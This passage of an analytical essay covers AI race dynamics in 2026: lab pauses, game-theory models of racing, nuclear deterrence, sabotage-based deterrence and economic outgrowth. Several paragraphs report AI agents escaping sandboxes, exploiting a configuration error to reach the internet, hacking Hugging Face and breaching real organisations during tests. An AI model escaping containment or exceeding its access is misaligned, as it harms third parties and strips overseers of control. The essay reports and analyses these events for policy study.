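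The models also give different results on secrecy. Fudenberg and Koh find that restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide their progress, because a firm that cheats can build a larger lead before its rival responds. In the 2013 model, more information increased the danger, because teams chose their precautions only once and could use the information only to decide how much risk to take. Real companies can respond to what they see, which makes the case for openness more convincing if they are trying to slow down together.

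### Pledges and pauses in 2026

In February 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, dropped its promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This is close to the rule in the 2013 model, where a team can take precautions only in proportion to its lead.

In July, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that describes companies and countries as being under intense pressure "not to unilaterally slow". The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing everyone's progress together.

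The pauses began that summer, after a group of OpenAI's AI agents broke out of a contained environment in July and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In August, OpenAI announced that it had paused some of its most advanced training and moved resources to safety (Heath, 2026, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*). It paused because an unreleased model had escaped its sandbox, a restricted environment for running AI. Axios reported that the pause lasted two weeks, though OpenAI held back its largest planned training run until 28 August.

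Anthropic said in a post on 31 August that it had also paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. In July, according to Anadolu Agency, it had disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during badly configured tests. Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, compared the industry that August to racing drivers under a caution flag, who all slow down at once, but noted that the companies had no formal agreement. Both companies had also had their own frightening incidents, so the timing doesn't show that either followed the other.

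On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for a slowdown in improving the best models. Within nine hours, the four biggest AI labs had endorsed a slower pace, according to Berkowitz (2026) in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI were among those who agreed. Three days later, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary, ETV Bharat reported, though he said Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety and security concerns.

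Zuckerberg may simply have thought the danger was smaller. But in Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm that is behind races until it catches up, even when the leading firms show restraint. *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, Martin's analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, doesn't include Meta among the top four companies.

Martin thinks Anthropic and OpenAI see their situation as a prisoner's dilemma. Both were preparing to go public at valuations of more than a trillion dollars, and AI stocks fell after the essay. If their situation is a prisoner's dilemma, the chief executives' statements change nothing by themselves. If the danger is high enough that restraint is also an equilibrium, the statements could help, because each company would slow down if it believed the others would.

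OpenAI paused again about a week later, after a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. It stopped training its most capable models for 11 days while it strengthened its security, and resumed on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause it had teams of AI agents try to escape, and fixed the weaknesses they found. Neither that article nor The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) mentions a rival pausing in response.

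### A delay without an incident

Anthropic's next pause is a better test of the models. On 30 November, Amodei announced that the company was delaying the main training run for its next flagship model from November to January, by at least six weeks. He said the company needed stronger safeguards and better alignment, and denied that a safety incident had caused the delay, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). He said the delay would continue if security still wasn't good enough in January.

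No rival had matched it by early December, as far as UA.News reports. According to thezvi's *AI #196*, OpenAI and Google had both released new models in the preceding weeks. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, did respond within hours. They proposed limiting how much more intelligent than humans AI could become, with society able to raise the limit as safety methods improved.

OpenAI also wants companies to publish their models' perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text. Publishing it could make hidden progress easier to see, which Fudenberg and Koh's work suggests would help. However, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that labs calculate perplexity differently, so outsiders can't easily compare their figures.

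A simple prisoner's dilemma would not predict a company slowing down alone, but the delay may have done Anthropic fairly little harm. Smaller-scale research continued, which Amodei said would make up for part of the lost time. The company had raised $81.3 billion from its share sale earlier in the month. Its shares rose 16% on the day of the announcement, according to the Chinese edition of the UA.News article, *六周的暂停期与“上限”限制*. But a broker recommended the shares that day, and they also joined a major stock index, so the rise is only weak evidence that investors liked the delay.

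A company might also slow down to influence its rivals. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that if a firm can convincingly commit to a slower pace, its competitors should slow down too, and all of them may gain. Six weeks is probably too short to test this. Because Anthropic weakened its earlier pledge, a new one may be less convincing.

Slowing down might even be profitable. Reed Albergotti, an editor at Semafor, argues that each new model costs far more than the last, so investors could more easily see how a slower company would make money. Jensen Huang, who runs the chip maker Nvidia, opposes a slowdown, which would reduce his company's hardware sales. Critics have long accused Anthropic of seeking rules that would hold back its competitors. None of these motives shows whether a slowdown would be good for anyone else.

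Amodei now says that only a law can make everyone comply. Among other things, he proposes that a company wait about 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build its successor. A law would also remove the risk that competitors who agree among themselves to slow down are accused of running a cartel. OpenAI has asked members of Congress whether such an agreement would be legal. But UA.News reports that President Trump was sceptical in September about calls for a slowdown. The White House accord that AI companies signed that month is voluntary.

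### What the pauses show about aligned AI

Misbehaving AI triggered both of OpenAI's pauses and apparently contributed to Anthropic's summer pause. Aligned systems would not have caused these incidents, so the companies might have had no reason to stop. The pauses therefore don't show that companies would slow down to protect workers or to give governments time to prepare for new weapons. An escaped model also gives a company an obvious moment to stop, whereas jobs may disappear over several years without a single alarming event.

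The events of 2026 are better evidence about the pressure to keep going. Anthropic weakened its promise to pause even though some of the dangers could hurt Anthropic itself. The pressure to keep going would probably be at least as strong if AI endangered only other people. The companies also showed that they could stop for a week or two and carry on, but nobody tested what they would do if a pause lasted a year and they lost most of their customers.

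The November delay comes closest to what a pause would look like in a world with aligned AI. Anthropic used the time partly to make its models harder to steal, which would still matter in that world because an obedient model would be dangerous if someone stole it. The delay was also meant to improve alignment, which would no longer be necessary.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) divides the incentive to race into three parts: impatience for future gains, the danger a firm imposes on others, and the contest between firms. An agreement among AI companies could weaken the contest, but it would give them no reason to consider harm to people outside the industry.

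Solving alignment could make companies race harder. In the example based on Fudenberg and Koh's model, both firms preferred racing to slowing down together unless racing carried more than a 5% annual risk of ending their profits. If aligned AI reduced that risk from 8% to 1%, the firms would switch from preferring to slow down together to preferring to race. They would make the same decision if racing also put a million people out of work without affecting either firm's profits.

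## Nuclear deterrence when one side expects to lose it

AI companies can copy and undercut one another, but states could also bomb each other's data centres. Nuclear weapons are a large part of why the strongest states avoid attacking one another directly. A state has second-strike capability if it can retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a first attack. Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, told Luisa Rodriguez of 80,000 Hours that a first strike would be suicidal as long as both sides can credibly do unacceptable damage in reply. This condition is known as mutual assured destruction. For example, if state A destroyed 950 of state B's 1,000 warheads, B could still hit dozens of A's cities with the other 50.

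The political scientist James Fearon argues that AI probably won't end nuclear deterrence. His chapter in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection Perry World House produced with RAND, uses the example of North Korea, which has a tiny economy and 7% of the population of the United States. Before nuclear weapons, such a country would have been almost helpless against a determined major power unless another one protected it. Nuclear weapons now make North Korea fairly safe from invasion, and having thousands more warheads has not given the United States any noticeable power to make it stop its weapons programme.

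Fearon compares older wars to wrestling matches, which depend on size, strength and skill. He compares nuclear crises to auctions, in which each side bids by accepting a greater risk of nuclear war. A state that is losing on the battlefield can still raise its bid. Better drones or a bigger economy would therefore not be enough to conquer a nuclear-armed rival. An attacker would also have to destroy the rival's weapons before launch, stop them from reaching their targets, or prevent anyone from giving the order to launch.

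### Finding every submarine and launcher

To disarm a rival in one attack, a state would have to find the rival's submarines, mobile missile launchers, bombers and hidden weapons stores, and destroy them all at about the same time. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) warn in *Against racing to AGI* that AI could make these weapons much easier to find, and that autonomous weapons could then attack them very quickly.

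The attack would have to be almost perfect. Suppose a rival has 100 nuclear weapons and the attacker has a 99% chance of destroying each one. If the outcomes are independent, the attacker has only a 37% chance of destroying them all. To have a 99% chance of complete success, it would need a 99.99% chance of destroying each weapon. The attacker also couldn't test the whole plan in advance. Fearon doubts that even a very capable AI could reliably estimate the odds for an untried operation with thousands of uncertain steps.

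Physics also helps the defender. An article in Lawfare describes submarines as small metal tubes scattered across a vast ocean, hundreds of feet below the surface. The defender can add decoys, and Edward Geist of RAND, whom Fearon cites, argues that combining data from enough sensors to identify the decoys may be beyond any computer. If AI somehow made submarines easy to find in the oceans, the United States, Russia and China could move their missile submarines into Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Qinghai Lake, respectively.

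AI Frontiers' *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* takes the opposite view. It accepts that a disarming strike is nearly impossible today, but argues that AI-assisted research could change this by the mid-2030s. The defender may also be too slow to respond. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) notes that the first American Columbia-class submarine has been under construction since 2020 and is due to be finished in 2031, and that the navy plans to use the class until late in the century. If AI greatly sped up research, an attacker might find a weakness long before the defender could build a new submarine.

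Some of Fearon's countermeasures are quicker, such as building decoys or keeping bombers in the air. Others would make the world more dangerous. For example, he suggests that a frightened state could hide nuclear weapons on the seabed, in distant orbits or inside its rival's territory. This might preserve deterrence, but it would give each side more weapons to lose, mishandle or mistake for the start of an attack. Fearon warns that restoring deterrence could be costly and risky.

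### Missile defence

The United States has spent over $500 billion on ballistic missile defence in 70 years, according to *The Golden Dome Proposal* (2026) by Frederick Lamb, a physicist who chaired the American Physical Society's 2025 study of the subject. President Trump's planned Golden Dome would be much more ambitious than earlier systems. When he announced its design in May 2025, he said it would cost $175 billion and be working before the end of his term (Science News, *Trump's 'Golden Dome' plan has a major obstacle*).

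The only American system for stopping intercontinental nuclear missiles is meant for a handful of North Korean ones, and it hasn't yet been shown to reliably stop a realistic attack, according to the American Physical Society's *The "Golden Dome"*, a conference abstract. The system tries to hit warheads in the middle of their flight, above the atmosphere, where there is no air to slow a light decoy, so a balloon and a warhead can follow the same path. The society's 2025 study concluded that for the next 15 years the system can't be expected to deal reliably with more than the simplest attacks by a few unsophisticated missiles, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Golden Dome*.

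Israel's Iron Dome reportedly stops 80% to 90% of the short-range rockets it tries to hit, but this is little evidence of how well a defense would stop intercontinental missiles. Even a 90% success rate would be far too low, because if Russia launched 500 warheads, 50 would get through. Lamb says that a single one exploding over a city would immediately kill millions of people.

AI might improve the sensors and interceptors, but the attacker could use AI too. It could also build missiles that change course at random, which no computer can predict. Fearon expects rivals would stop relying on missiles if the shield became nearly perfect. Smugglers already get huge quantities of drugs across borders, and he thinks a state could smuggle in small nuclear devices the same way. American missile defence already seems to have encouraged Russia to develop Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that would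 travel underneath any shield.

An imperfect shield could still be dangerous when combined with a first strike. Suppose A destroys 95% of B's 1,000 warheads on the ground, and A's shield then stops 80% of the rest. Only ten would reach A. If B had launched all 1,000 first, 200 would have got through. B therefore has reason to fear a shield that couldn't protect A from a full attack, even if A's leaders sincerely think of it as a defence.

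This is a security dilemma, in which A's defence makes B less safe and B's response then endangers A. A's good intentions don't solve the problem, because B can't be sure they will last.

### Attacks on command systems

A state could also try to stop its rival's leaders from contacting their forces. Fearon thinks a cyberattack on communications would probably do only temporary damage, so the attacker would still have to destroy the rival's weapons or overthrow its government before communications recovered. The defender could disconnect critical systems from outside networks and use printed code tables that no hacker can reach. The weapons need little modern technology. Lawfare's article notes that the first nuclear bombs contained no computers, and that intercontinental missiles can work with 1950s technology.

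Fearon can't offer much protection against an AI that could brainwash or blackmail the people in charge. But he says that if such an AI existed, nuclear weapons might not be among our five biggest problems. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, whose paper I discuss below, object that a threat isn't improbable just because it is hard to imagine.

Fearon makes a strong case that no government could be highly confident of disarming a well-prepared rival, but his case depends on the rival having time to prepare. A state might also act out of fear because it expects to lose its deterrent, even if that expectation is wrong.

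### Why a declining state might attack first

Fearon described the problem in a 1995 article about why rational states fight wars that leave both sides worse off. Suppose two states are dividing a prize worth 1 a year, such as the revenue from a disputed region. If they fight today, each has a 50% chance of winning, and the winner keeps the whole prize forever. War also costs each side 0.1 a year from then on. But one state is ahead in AI, so its chance of winning will rise to 90% next year. Both states value a payoff next year at 0.9 times the same payoff this year, so receiving 1 every year is worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 in total.

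If the declining state fights now, it can expect 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4 a year, which is worth 4 in total. If it waits, its chance of winning will fall to 10%, and fighting will be worth (0.1 − 0.1) × 10 = 0. The rising state can then keep the whole prize, because its rival would gain nothing by fighting. The most the rising state can offer to prevent a war today is this year's entire prize. Peace is therefore worth at most 1 to the declining state, so it attacks.

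| | Declining state | Rising state |
|---|---|---|
| **War now** | 4 | 4 |
| **Peace without a binding promise** | at most 1 | at least 9 |
| **Equal shares every year, if both could be held to it** | 5 | 5 |

Both states would prefer equal shares to war, and the rising state would promise to keep the shares equal. But next year it could break that promise without being punished, so its rival has no reason to believe it. This is a commitment problem, in which a deal fails because one side can't credibly promise to keep it once it has grown stronger.

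Rapid progress in AI could cause a war that slower progress would not. With these numbers, a shift of more than about 7 percentage points in a single year is enough to cause a war. If the same 40-point shift took eight years, at 5 points a year, the rising state could keep the peace by giving its rival a large enough share each year, starting with 85% of the prize.

Secure nuclear weapons help prevent war by making it more destructive. If war reduced each side's payoff by 0.45 a year instead of 0.1, fighting now would be worth only 0.5 to the declining state, and half of this year's prize would be enough to keep the peace. But a state that expects to lose its deterrent faces a rival that can still retaliate today. An all-out attack now would be ruinous, while waiting might leave the state defenceless, so a limited attack on the rival's AI programme could look like the best option.

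In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney considers how the United States might reassure China if it were about to develop superintelligence alone. He finds it difficult to imagine a promise that would still bind the United States once it could defeat everyone else. The United States could design its AI to refuse to help overthrow foreign governments and to block any attempt to build a replacement without this rule, but he thinks the country might be reluctant to constrain itself that much. Such an AI would also have to disobey its owner if the owner changed its mind, so perfect obedience makes the commitment problem harder to solve.

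The rising state might still choose not to use its advantage. Delaney notes that the United States could lose trade and growth in a confrontation with China, and perhaps some of its cities if a few Chinese warheads survived. China would have to decide whether to rely on American restraint.

### Mutual assured AI malfunction

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose using the threat of limited attacks to keep the peace. They expect a state to sabotage a rival's AI project if it thinks the project is about to give the rival overwhelming power. If every state knows this, none has much to gain from seeking such power. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM.

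The threatened actions escalate from spying and covert sabotage to open cyberattacks and physical attacks on data centres. Delaney's list for a US–China confrontation also includes assassinating researchers, using small nuclear weapons against AI infrastructure, and setting off nuclear weapons high above the United States to destroy electronics. In Root's model of the two countries, mutual sabotage was itself the bad equilibrium. Proponents of MAIM hope that the threat of sabotage will usually make carrying it out unnecessary.

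*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) argues that the threat is credible. The most advanced AI needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centres too large and hot to hide underground easily. Security at most AI companies is poor, and the supply of the best chips is easy to disrupt. A company could fix these weaknesses, but the work would slow it down. Under MAIM, a state attacks a rival's project before it succeeds, so the state doesn't need to be able to survive an attack and then retaliate, as it does in nuclear deterrence. The threat can work even if nobody can prove who carried out the attack.

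Several measures could make MAIM more stable. States could tell each other in advance which actions would provoke which responses, improve their cyberattacks so that they don't need to use missiles, and build data centres far from cities. They could also use AI systems to inspect each other's projects without revealing secrets. Hendrycks and Khoja hope MAIM would hold for some years, until states could move to an arrangement they could verify better.

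Delaney estimates a 70% chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone had superintelligence. Given that, he thinks there is a 60% chance that China would sabotage American AI enough to delay it by at least six months, and a 60% chance that the United States would then back down. Multiplying these gives about a 25% chance that all three happen. These numbers are one researcher's guesses, but they show that MAIM needs several things to go right. The first estimate also depends partly on Fearon being wrong, because China has less reason to attack if its nuclear weapons would still protect it.

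Jason Ross Arnold, in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), argues that states would struggle to observe one another's progress reliably. Satellite images may show a data centre, but not a new algorithm that makes the same chips far more useful. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM, and that MAIM would at least give states a reason to accept inspections. That is a fair defence of inspections, but it doesn't show that sabotage would work without them.

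It is also unclear what should trigger an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest acting when a large fleet of AI systems is designing its own successors without human help. In *Refining MAIM*, an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, David Abecassis considers the proposed red lines unclear and impossible to monitor. He has also argued that this cycle of AI designing AI might take only days or weeks, leaving rivals no time to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections are for months to years, and that vague threats can still deter. For example, the United States has never said exactly how destructive a cyberattack would have to be to provoke a nuclear response, but nobody has used one to take down its power grid.

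However, a power cut is obvious when it happens. AI companies already use AI to help build its successors, and Delaney points out that a country could increase this use gradually, so that no single step seemed worth a war. A rival that expected this might attack too early.

The most serious objection is that sabotage could lead to war. The same data centres may run banks, hospitals and military systems, so an attack meant to stop one AI project could look like an attack on the whole country. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND add that the threat may not deter anyone, because a state loses about as much by giving up its project as by having it destroyed. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that small attacks would act as warnings before large ones, and that preparing for sabotage would still slow the project down. But they write that without cooperation, escalation between rational states is unavoidable.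 MAIM therefore seems more useful for getting states to negotiate an agreement than as a substitute for one.

Aligned AI would remove one reason for sabotage, the fear that a rival's superintelligence would escape. But it would also make the rival more frightening, because a superintelligence that reliably follows an enemy's orders is a greater threat to a government than one that might ignore them.

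### When nobody knows who is ahead

So far, we have assumed that both sides know the odds. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) argues that uncertainty about the balance of power can itself cause war. AI's abilities are harder to assess than the size of a missile arsenal, and tests of them are often misleading. One side might also have secretly hacked the other's systems, so that the victim enters a crisis without knowing how weak it is.

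In the earlier example, suppose each state believes it has a 70% chance of winning. After the cost of war, each expects 0.6 of the prize a year from fighting, so neither will accept less than that in a deal. Together they require at least 1.2, but there is only 1 to divide. War can therefore happen even though neither state is declining and both would keep their promises.

Fearon thinks uncertainty could also have the opposite effect. Generals who suspect that hackers have broken into their side's systems may be less willing to start a complicated operation. If both sides have this doubt, cyberattacks could make war slightly less likely. The outcome depends on whether AI makes leaders overestimate their chances or doubt their weapons, and there isn't much evidence either way.

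Fear can make a crisis worse even if no disarming strike is possible. Suppose a government rates the harm it would suffer at 100 if it were struck first, 95 if it struck first and faced retaliation, and zero if there were peace. It would strike only if it thought the chance of being attacked was above 95%. If its leaders believed that AI had reduced the harm from striking first to 60, it would strike at any chance above 60%. Its rival would know this and have more reason to strike first.

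Rendall and colleagues think preventive war is possible but not inevitable. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, cyberattacks may not stop an AI programme, and the authors find it hard to imagine China or the United States starting a war with a nuclear power over research that looks harmless. But the United States risked nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis, and they think leaders might take a similar risk if a rival's AI were visibly improving itself. Taiwan adds to the danger because it makes a large share of the world's advanced chips and its status is already disputed.

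They also doubt that China is racing to build superintelligence, and worry that American talk of a race could persuade it to start. In another chapter of the RAND collection, Karl Mueller likewise argues that leaders' beliefs about AI matter more for deterrence than how quickly it advances.

### How the rivalry could settle

Permanent high alert seems the easiest bad outcome to reach, because it only requires states to fear a disarming strike. Each would keep its missiles ready to launch within minutes, and might let machines make part of the launch decision. *Out of the Loop Again* (2025) explains that faster and stealthier weapons leave less time to respond, which encourages states to automate retaliation. The Soviet Union built its Dead Hand system to do this.

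On 26 September 1983, a Soviet warning system falsely reported an American nuclear attack, and the officer on duty decided it was a false alarm. AI might make warning systems more accurate, but an obedient AI with orders to retaliate would still retaliate if its information were wrong. Even a 1% annual chance of accidental war would add up to a 63% chance over a century. Neither side could safely relax its alert alone, since that would leave it more exposed to the strike it feared.

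Preventive war might not stop a rival for good either. If one state destroyed another's data centres, the loser could rebuild them, perhaps underground, and would have more reason to hate its attacker. The winner would have to keep watching and attacking. Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran from developing nuclear weapons, which have also required repeated action.

The rivalry could also end with one state dominating all the others, either by disarming them or by stopping them from building comparable AI. A country might achieve this through economic growth without attacking anyone. Its dominance could prevent further nuclear wars, but people in the other countries would depend on a government they couldn't vote out or resist. The dominant state's own citizens might not be much safer. Fearon says that if AI could give its owner almost unlimited power, no system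 of accountability would be secure enough for people to trust even their own government with it.

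## A country that outgrows the rest of the world

One state could also dominate all the others by growing. If its economy became many times larger than everyone else's combined, it could outspend and out-invent them without attacking anyone or breaking a treaty. Bostrom calls a lead that would let one actor achieve complete world domination a "decisive strategic advantage". The obvious way to get one is to have better weapons. *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), an essay from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, examines whether economic growth could be enough.

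### Robots that build robots

A company that builds a second factory today has to find people to work in it, so the supply of workers limits how many machines are worth building, however cheap the machines become. Binder (2026) argues in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* that AI able to do any remote job could also operate robots, which would remove this limit. Suppose a robot costs $30,000 and works day and night in place of people paid $30 an hour. It does $720 worth of work a day, so it pays for itself in six weeks. Its owner can then buy another robot, and the robots can build the next factory. This could lead to very fast growth, called an industrial explosion.

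The speed depends on how long the machines take to reproduce themselves. If mines, factories and power stations worth $100 billion could make $70 billion worth of new ones a year, after replacing whatever wore out, and the new ones immediately started making more, the total would double in about a year. Binder estimates the actual doubling time from American government tables for 2017, which record what each of 402 industries buys from the others. He calculates which mix of industries could expand fastest while supplying one another with everything they need. That economy would produce mainly machinery, metals and energy, and its physical output would double roughly every year with no new technology beyond the AI and robots.

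Binder's longer study, *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 1*, also accounts for the cost of robots and computers, poorer ores and construction delays, and gets a doubling time of nine months to 1.2 years. In his example, this rises to 1.2 to 2.2 years if people consume part of the output. *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 3* finds that output could double every four to eight months if firms changed their methods to suit cheap robot labour. For example, a 1947 steel mill with fifty workers might be a better investment than a 2017 mill with five workers and far more machinery. Forethought also expects a doubling time of about a year soon after AGI, and thinks it could eventually fall to a few weeks.

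Growth would start more slowly, because the robots and the factories to make them don't exist yet. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up?* finds that robot production now doubles about every three years on average. A shortage of high-precision reducers, a kind of gearbox, limits production of humanoid robots to roughly 500,000 a year, about 30 times current output, though Epoch expects the limit to rise. In Binder's model of the transition, electricity generation first doubles in about four years, then doubles again in two. This slower start would give other countries some time to respond.

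Most economists don't expect AGI to speed up growth nearly this much. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, argue that "weak links" would restrain growth, because if production needs many different tasks, the ones machines do badly hold back the rest. Binder replies that if people still had to do one task in 20, workers freed from the other 19 could take it over, and production could grow 20-fold before running short of workers. This assumes that machines can do the other 19. Someone who reposted Moorhouse's interview with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), on the Effective Altruism Forum commented that Binder's work shows an industrial explosion is possible but gives very little indication of how likely it is. That seems right, since Binder starts by assuming full automation.

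### How quickly a lead grows

Suppose a country produces 25% of the world's output and grows by 25% a year, while everyone else grows by 3%. It will produce 90% of the world's output after about 17 years. Its output starts at a third of everyone else's combined and has to reach nine times theirs, so the ratio has to rise 27-fold. The ratio grows by a factor of 1.25/1.03 each year, so this takes ln 27 / ln(1.25/1.03) years. If the country doubles its output every year instead, it reaches 90% in about five years.

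| Years | Share if it grows 25% a year | Share if it doubles every year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 25% |
| 2 | 33% | 56% |
| 5 | 47% | 90% |
| 10 | 70% | 99.6% |
| 17 | 90% | over 99.9% |

After 17 years, the other countries produce 65% more than they did at the start, while the leader produces 44 times as much as it did at the start.

The calculation assumes that no other country copies the leader. If every other country also began doubling its output each year, but started two years after the leader, the leader's share would rise to 56% and stay there. With a one-year delay, it would stop at 39%. The final share therefore depends mostly on how long the others take to copy the leader, and much less on exactly how fast the robots multiply.

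Forethought considers a more extreme possibility, in which larger economies grow faster. AI could turn extra output into extra labour, including research that would speed up growth further. Suppose one bloc produces 60 units and initially grows by 6% a year, while another produces 40 and initially grows by 4%. Each bloc's growth rate then rises in proportion to its output. After ten years they produce 150 and 67 units. After 15 years they produce 600 and 100, so the larger bloc's share has risen from 60% to 86% even though both have the same technology.

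This result depends on whether doubling the number of machines more than doubles output. If output exactly doubles, as in Binder's calculation, large and small economies that reinvest the same share of their output grow at the same rate. If output less than doubles, the smaller economy grows faster and catches up. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to Explosive Growth* criticises forecasts of explosive growth for relying on such "knife edge conditions". This objection does less damage to the forecast of fast growth itself. If output rose by only 87% each time the number of machines doubled, growth would slow by a little over a third by the time there were 100 times as many machines. But even this small shortfall would make a larger economy's lead shrink.

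### Whether the others could keep up

Trade can make it harder for one country to outgrow the rest of the world. In Forethought's model, a country with 25% of world output can't do so if the other countries trade with one another, because together they form a larger and faster-growing economy. It would first need to produce more than half of world output. Forethought thinks the United States might reach that share, since Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the industrial revolution. A 25% share can't rise eightfold, but if the ratio of American output to everyone else's did, from one third to eight thirds, the United States would produce about 73% of world output. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half.

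But no country makes everything it needs. To make advanced chips alone, the United States would have to rediscover what the Dutch company ASML knows. Forethought considers a scenario in which trade suddenly ends and every country's output falls to a third of its previous level. An economy that doubled every year would recover in about 19 months, so a country might accept the loss if it expected to dominate afterwards. It might also threaten to cut off trade to get better terms.

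Copying is a bigger obstacle, because a lagging country can use discoveries without paying to make them. Japan and South Korea grew rapidly in the twentieth century largely by adopting technology that richer countries already had. By 2022 each produced about $47,000 per person, against about $52,000 in the United States, according to a chart in Forethought's essay. AI methods have spread much faster. The Chinese company DeepSeek, for example, built its R1 model by copying and improving on American training techniques.

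The leader's own companies might help the others catch up. Suppose American firms have the best AI, but Germany has factories and experienced workers. The American firms could earn a lot by having their AI teach German workers to build robots in those factories. If one firm refused, a competitor would take the contract. Germany would then have robots that could build the next generation of robots. For this reason, Forethought expects most manufacturing after AGI to happen outside the United States, unless the US government stops it.

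Espionage might become harder, though. A commenter on LessWrong, a forum that hosts a copy of the essay, argues that once AI replaces human researchers, no person will know the important secrets and no human spy will be able to join the team. The commenter thinks even a small nation with a head start of years, or perhaps months, could then outgrow everyone else unless the others attacked it or imposed a very strong trade embargo. But AI developers have had trouble keeping their models contained, so it isn't clear that AIs doing research in a data centre would keep secrets better than people do.

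Rivals could also use sabotage or preventive war to stop a leader that they had failed to slow through copying and espionage. Forethought deliberately leaves out military responses. It concludes that the country ahead in AI probably could outgrow the world, but only with a large, coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading. It considers this most likely if the United States and its allies extended their restrictions on chip exports to outgrow authoritarian countries. A small group that had seized power might also do it, since obedient AI would let the group block trades that private firms wanted to make.

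The members of a winning bloc would have to trust one another. If 51 of 100 equal partners outgrew the other 49, 26 of the 51 could do the same to the remaining 25. Forethought thinks a shared ideology could prevent this, and a single country's government could stop part of its economy from breaking away.

### How much growth Earth allows

In simplified models of self-improving AI, progress goes to infinity, which Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* calls implausible. Endless growth in robot factories is implausible too, because they need energy. People use about 20 terawatts (trillion watts) of energy, and about 173,000 terawatts of sunlight reach the top of the atmosphere. Even if people could capture all of it, their energy use could double only 13 times. Solar panels that are 20% efficient and cover a tenth of the world's land would supply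 about 500 terawatts, which is 25 times current use, or between four and five doublings.

Nuclear power could provide more, but nearly all the energy people use eventually becomes heat, which Earth has to radiate into space. 80,000 Hours' *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI* describes this as the hardest limit to engineer around. If people used 100 times as much energy as today, and none of it came from sunlight that Earth would have absorbed anyway, the extra heat would be about 4 watts per square metre of the planet's surface, which is similar to the warming effect of doubling the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. If energy use doubled every year, it would reach that level in less than seven years. Each country would keep the output of its own power stations while everyone shared the heat, so rivals could make the planet much hotter even if they would all prefer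 a limit.

Minerals would limit growth less than one might expect. According to Part 1 of Binder's study, known reserves of iron ore would last about 76 years at the current rate of mining, and total resources are more than four times as large. Copper is scarcer. Miners have extracted about 800 million tonnes so far, and an estimated 5 to 6 billion tonnes remain, including undiscovered deposits. In an economy ten times the size of today's, miners would work ores containing about 0.15% copper, down from 0.5% now. Below about 0.1%, extracting the metal could take hundreds of times as much energy. But aluminium, the most abundant metal in Earth's crust, can replace copper in most electrical equipment. Oil would run out sooner. Building an economy four times the size of today's would use up most of the remaining oil reserves, and Binder expects an economy that avoided fossil fuels to double closer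 to every two years than every year.

These limits leave room for an enormous lead. If the country in the earlier example doubled its output six times while the others kept growing by 3% a year, it would have about 95% of world output, and the world would produce only 17 times as much as today. But if the leader then reached a limit and stopped growing, and the others got the same technology and also doubled their output every year, they would catch up in a little over four years.

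The United States and China each have about 6% of the world's land. If sunlight became the main limit on output and every country had equally good technology, neither could keep 90% of world output using only its own territory. To do so, either country would have to buy or seize land elsewhere, use the oceans, or claim resources beyond Earth. A lead in output is therefore likely to be temporary unless the leader uses it to get lasting control of something else.

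### Turning output into power

Binder argues that an automated economy could outproduce any rival in every kind of weapon and would need fewer and fewer soldiers to use them. If two countries are the same size and their production doubles every year once they automate, a two-year head start would give the leader four times its rival's production. But even 90% of world output wouldn't by itself remove a rival's nuclear deterrent. The leader would also need a way to disarm its rivals, or enough economic control to make them obey.

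A small technological advantage can sometimes matter more than a large economy. In 1511 about 1,200 men under the Portuguese commander Afonso de Albuquerque captured Malacca, one of Asia's richest trading ports. The defenders had guns too, but the Portuguese were better at fighting from ships, and Chinese merchants with grievances against the sultan helped them. Portugal held the city for 130 years but never controlled much of the interior, so the conquest is better evidence that a small lead can win an important trade route than that it can win a continent.

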